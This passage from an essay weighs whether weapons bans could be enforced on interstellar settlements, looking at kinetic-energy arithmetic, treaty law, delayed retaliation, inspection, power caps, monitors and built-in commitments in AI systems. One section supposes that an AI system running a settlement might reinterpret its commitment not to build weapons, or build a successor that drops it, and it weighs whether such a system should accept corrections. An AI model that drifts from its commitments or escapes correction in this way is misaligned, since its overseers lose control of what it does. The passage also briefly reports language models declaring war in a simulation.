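and *c* is the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed, γ is about 1.005. A craft of 1,000 kilograms therefore carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, or roughly 108 megatons of TNT, with no warhead aboard. That is about twice the yield of the largest bomb anyone has exploded. At the 17 kilometres a second of Voyager 1, a probe now leaving the Solar System, the same mass would carry the energy of about 35 tonnes of TNT.

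Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, makes similar calculations to judge whether a hostile civilisation would attack the Earth, and notes that the reasoning also applies to a home world and its colonies. At three-quarters of light speed, every 1,000 kilograms of a spacecraft has the kinetic energy of 11,000 megatons of TNT, more than the 6,500 megatons he gives for all the world's nuclear weapons. He concludes that any craft able to travel between stars in a reasonable time is a weapon of mass destruction.

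If lawyers counted a fast starship as a weapon of mass destruction, Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty would ban fast starships altogether. If they counted only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, inspectors could remove all of these from a craft and it could still destroy a city by crashing into it. Better engines increase the danger. Gwern Branwen's essay *Colder Wars* quotes the novelist Larry Niven's rule that a rocket drive is as efficient a weapon as it is a drive. The same problem arises when the engine isn't on the craft. Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send tiny probes to Alpha Centauri, would push them with a powerful laser that could also burn a target.

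The treaties mostly judge equipment that has both peaceful and military uses by its purpose or design. Both the Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement exempt equipment "necessary for peaceful exploration". A starship's engine would pass such a test because its purpose is travel.

A ban on conduct avoids the problem. Examples are the Moon Agreement's ban on hostile acts and the Environmental Modification Convention of 1978, which Haqq-Misra counts among the laws that extend to space. The convention's 78 parties may not manipulate natural processes, on Earth or in outer space, to cause one another widespread, long-lasting or severe damage, but the techniques themselves remain lawful. Steering an asteroid into a planet might break this convention, but ramming the planet with a spacecraft probably would not, since no natural process is involved.

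One weakness of conduct bans is that the first sign of a breach may be the attack itself. Korhonen roughly estimates that a telescope like Hubble might notice a large probe approaching at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact. A useful rule would therefore have to forbid an earlier step.

One possible rule would require every approaching craft to announce itself and start braking at a set distance from its destination. A craft that slows from a tenth of light speed at a hundredth of Earth's gravity needs almost ten years to stop and covers nearly half a light-year while doing so. If an announced craft failed to start braking at that distance, the people at its destination would notice about six months later, when they saw no light from its engine, and would have more than four years to prepare. A rocket's braking exhaust would be hard to miss. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, explaining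 an analysis of intergalactic war by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, calls it a giant beacon pointed at the defender. The rule would not help against an unannounced craft, except by making any such craft suspect.

### A response that takes 110 years

States kept the old treaties partly because a breach would free their rivals to do the same or worse, and soon. Distance would delay their response. News of a breach 10 light-years away takes 10 years to arrive, and a craft sent in response at a tenth of light speed takes another 100, so any punishment comes 110 years after the breach.

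A government that wants to enforce the ban promptly needs faster spacecraft, but these carry more kinetic energy, which makes them better weapons.

| Speed of the response | Years from breach to response | Energy per 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of light speed | 110 | 108 megatons |
| One-quarter | 50 | about 700 megatons |
| One-half | 30 | about 3,300 megatons |
| Three-quarters | 23 | about 11,000 megatons |
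| Laser beam | 20 | carries no mass |

A penalty that far off may not deter the people deciding whether to break the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 2% chance of falling each year and doesn't care what happens afterwards. It has an 11% chance of surviving for 110 years, so a punishment delayed that long has to be about nine times as large as the gain from cheating to deter it. With a 20-year delay, one and a half times the gain would be enough. An AI system that expected to run for thousands of years would have less reason to ignore a distant penalty.

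The punishment might also be far too weak when it arrived. The people planning it would have seen the offender's industry only as it was on the day of the breach. If that industry doubled every ten years and did not run out of material, it would be about 2,000 times larger 110 years later.

The formal procedures would work no better. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice of withdrawal. If a party 10 light-years away announced its withdrawal, Earth would receive the notice 10 years later, and the party could lawfully arm a year after that. Even a radio reply from Earth would not arrive until year 20, nine years after the party was free to arm. A single question and answer under the treaty's consultation rules would also take 20 years. Article XII provides for "visits", but Haqq-Misra doubts that states could send a representative to inspect another state's interstellar equipment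 at all.

The victim of an interstellar attack may not know whom to punish. Branwen points out that investigators can trace a nuclear bomb on Earth through the isotopes in its fallout, but an attacker from another star could push a comet at a planet from the victim's own outer system. Forensic work would then trace the comet only to that system. Branwen expects mutual deterrence to fail for this reason and thinks first strikes are nearly certain.

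Korhonen disagrees. During the Cold War, each side kept missiles on alert because an attack might destroy them within half an hour, which risked accidents. With flight times of decades or centuries, survivors could take years to build weapons and still retaliate, so much of that risk would disappear. An attacker also could not be sure of killing everyone who might retaliate.

That is a reasonable argument that slow retaliation could deter an attempt at extermination. It doesn't apply to a weapons ban, which also has to deter smaller offences. A government might send a fleet on a century-long journey to avenge a destroyed planet, but it is unlikely to do so because somebody built a banned laser.

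### Inspection before departure

Parties that cannot respond to a distant breach can still examine a craft before it leaves. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, provides a partial precedent. It limits how many microbes a spacecraft may carry, with stricter limits for destinations that might have life. Its standards are not binding, but Haqq-Misra notes that most state space agencies follow them. Engineers have to meet the limits before launch because nobody can clean a probe once it is on Mars. COSPAR has no specific rules yet for interstellar missions.

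Inspection before departure has the great advantage that a cheat would quickly face consequences at home. If a state hid 20 armed probes among 10,000 harmless ones, and inspectors examined them all with a 90% chance of recognising each armed one, they would have only a 12% chance of finding all 20. But they would be practically certain to find at least one, which would be enough to stop the launch if the rules held the whole batch until the inspection ended.

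Inspectors would need to check craft as quickly as they were launched. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which small, fast, self-copying probes leave in a single brief period and eventually settle most of the places anyone will ever settle. A state that expected to win such a race would resist waiting for inspection. Inspection also covers only launches from places with inspectors. Once a settlement can launch its own craft, it needs inspectors too, and the number of such settlements grows with every generation.

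The larger difficulty is that a harmless cargo can become dangerous later. A self-copying factory might leave the Solar System with no weapons aboard, then build thousands of them from the first asteroid it reached.

### Limits on what a craft can build

The parties could therefore restrict the factory itself. They might leave out designs for large engines and lasers, cap the number of copies, or cap the settlement's power supply. Of these, a cap on power has the clearest physical basis. With one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, a settlement would need at least 14 years to accelerate 1,000 kilograms to a tenth of light speed, even if it wasted no energy.

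But one gigawatt is too little to support a large civilisation. Humanity now uses roughly 20,000 gigawatts, enough to launch such a craft every six or seven hours. Any cap low enough to rule out weapons would limit the settlement to the size of a city, and its inhabitants, or the AI systems running it, would have an obvious reason to break the cap.

A lack of engine designs would be an even weaker barrier. Haqq-Misra stresses that interstellar missions cannot count on supplies from home, so they must be able to make and repair nearly everything. Settlers with such versatile workshops could probably work out how to make an engine. If they couldn't, an ally could radio them the plans, which would arrive in ten years. Limits of this kind are most useful for delay, perhaps providing a few decades in which a young settlement cannot threaten its neighbours.

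### Monitors and shared settlements

Rival states could each send a monitor with the craft, as Antarctic parties send observers to each other's stations. The monitors would see a breach immediately and could report it by radio. The breach would also be harder to deny with several independent witnesses present.

After a journey of 100 years, a monitor would probably depend on the people it was watching for power and spare parts, and they could feed it false data or dismantle it. The parties might agree to treat the monitor's silence as a breach, but radios also fail by accident, and it would be reckless to start a war over a broken antenna. Arming the monitor so that it could enforce the ban would put a weapon in the system, which the ban is meant to prevent.

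A stronger version would send settlers from several parties to each star. If one of them armed, the others could respond within months, which would restore the reciprocity lost over interstellar distances. But rivals would then have a new planetary system to divide between them, much like Britain, Argentina and Chile on the Antarctic Peninsula. Danaher argues that isolated peoples have little to fight over, which counts against this plan because it would end their isolation. The plan is probably worth the risk only where several parties would have gone to the same star anyway.

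### Commitments built into the AI systems

AI systems would probably run the early settlements, and their designers could give them a lasting commitment not to build or use certain weapons. An AI with that commitment could refuse a forbidden order without waiting for instructions from home. Haqq-Misra expects communication delays to make interstellar missions somewhat independent, so the values designers give the systems may matter more than any order they receive later.

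AI copies could keep a weapons ban more reliably than human descendants. People born in a settlement never agreed to the ban, and they may see it as a rule that people on a distant planet imposed on their great-grandparents. An AI can compare each copy of itself with the original, bit by bit, and reject any that differ. 80,000 Hours warns that constitutions seldom last long and that anyone writing one for space should start out very sceptical, but it also quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that whoever runs the expansion might fix a settlement's values for billions of years.

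Exact copying preserves an AI system's software, but the system's behaviour also depends on its circumstances. A system that sincerely refuses to build weapons may decide, when it meets a threat its designers never imagined, that a large laser counts as defence. It may also design a successor instead of copying itself, and that successor might not share the commitment. Before launch, rivals would have to verify that the commitment was real and would survive both new threats and redesign. Nobody can yet verify that about an AI system, and a failure might not show until the craft was light-years away.

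Designers would also have to choose whether anyone could change the commitment later. If the system accepts corrections from Earth, as 80,000 Hours suggests uncrewed missions should, whoever controls the transmitter can order it to arm. If it accepts no corrections, a mistake in the wording is permanent. Requiring signed approval from several rival governments would guard against a takeover by one of them, but only while those governments, or successors the AI recognised, still existed.

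Built-in commitments are the only one of the four methods that could work without continued outside help, but they are also the hardest to check. Before departure, inspectors would have to examine the software as well as the cargo, and developers who regard their AI systems as trade or military secrets would object.

### Whether distance removes the motive

An unenforceable ban matters less if nobody wants to fight. Korhonen supports Ćirković's point that invaders could find the same materials around undefended stars, and adds that a crew able to live for centuries aboard a ship must already know how to recycle nearly everything. Such a crew would gain little by robbing an inhabited system.

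Wiblin explains why distance also favours defence. Someone firing a laser from the Andromeda galaxy at the Milky Way would aim using a picture 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict where a star would be by then, but not a habitat that changed course at random. Solid projectiles can correct their aim on the way, but the defender has time to see them and needs only to deflect them slightly. An attacker would therefore use more resources in the war than it could hope to gain.

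This argument is reassuring about galaxies but less so about neighbouring stars, because a laser's target 10 light-years away has had only 20 years to move by the time the beam arrives. The argument also assumes a mature civilisation scattered among countless moving habitats. Wiblin says a civilisation clustered around a few predictable planets would be highly vulnerable. New settlements would be clustered in this way at first.

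Fear, the motive that worried Torres, might also persist across interstellar distances. Korhonen thinks the most dangerous neighbour is one confined to a single star system, because it could lose everything in one attack and cannot tell what others intend. *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024) describes a simulation in which language models played civilisations. Without communication delays, the militaristic ones declared war as soon as they met anyone. With delays, they attacked weaker civilisations directly, while the others either used the extra time to prepare or fell further behind. Language models acting out a story are weak evidence about real settlements, but the result suggests that delay does not help everyone equally.

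Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, gives a more rigorous reason to hesitate before striking first. In Dam's model, a civilisation that has found a neighbour can attack it, cooperate with it or do neither, without knowing who else is nearby. An unseen third party might punish an attacker or help a victim. In one example, the neighbour is a known aggressor, and the civilisation can expect to survive 2.63 of three periods if it attacks, compared with 1.91 if it does neither. Even then, attacking is certain to be the better choice only if the chance that an unseen party will act is at most 44.5%. That limit falls to 3.9% if the civilisation plans over 200 periods instead of three.

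Dam's result undercuts Branwen's near certainty about first strikes, but it does not prove that restraint is safe. It weakens any confident argument that ignores third parties, including arguments for cooperation, and it does not apply to a civilisation that knows every other choice would destroy it.

If mature civilisations are hard to dislodge, whoever settles a place first will probably keep it. Wiblin concludes that a relatively short land grab will decide who owns what for the rest of time. Rivals would then have little reason to fight after settling, but a strong reason to stop each other from leaving. Such a fight would begin inside the Solar System, where governments could still inspect each other's craft and respond to a breach of a weapons ban within months.
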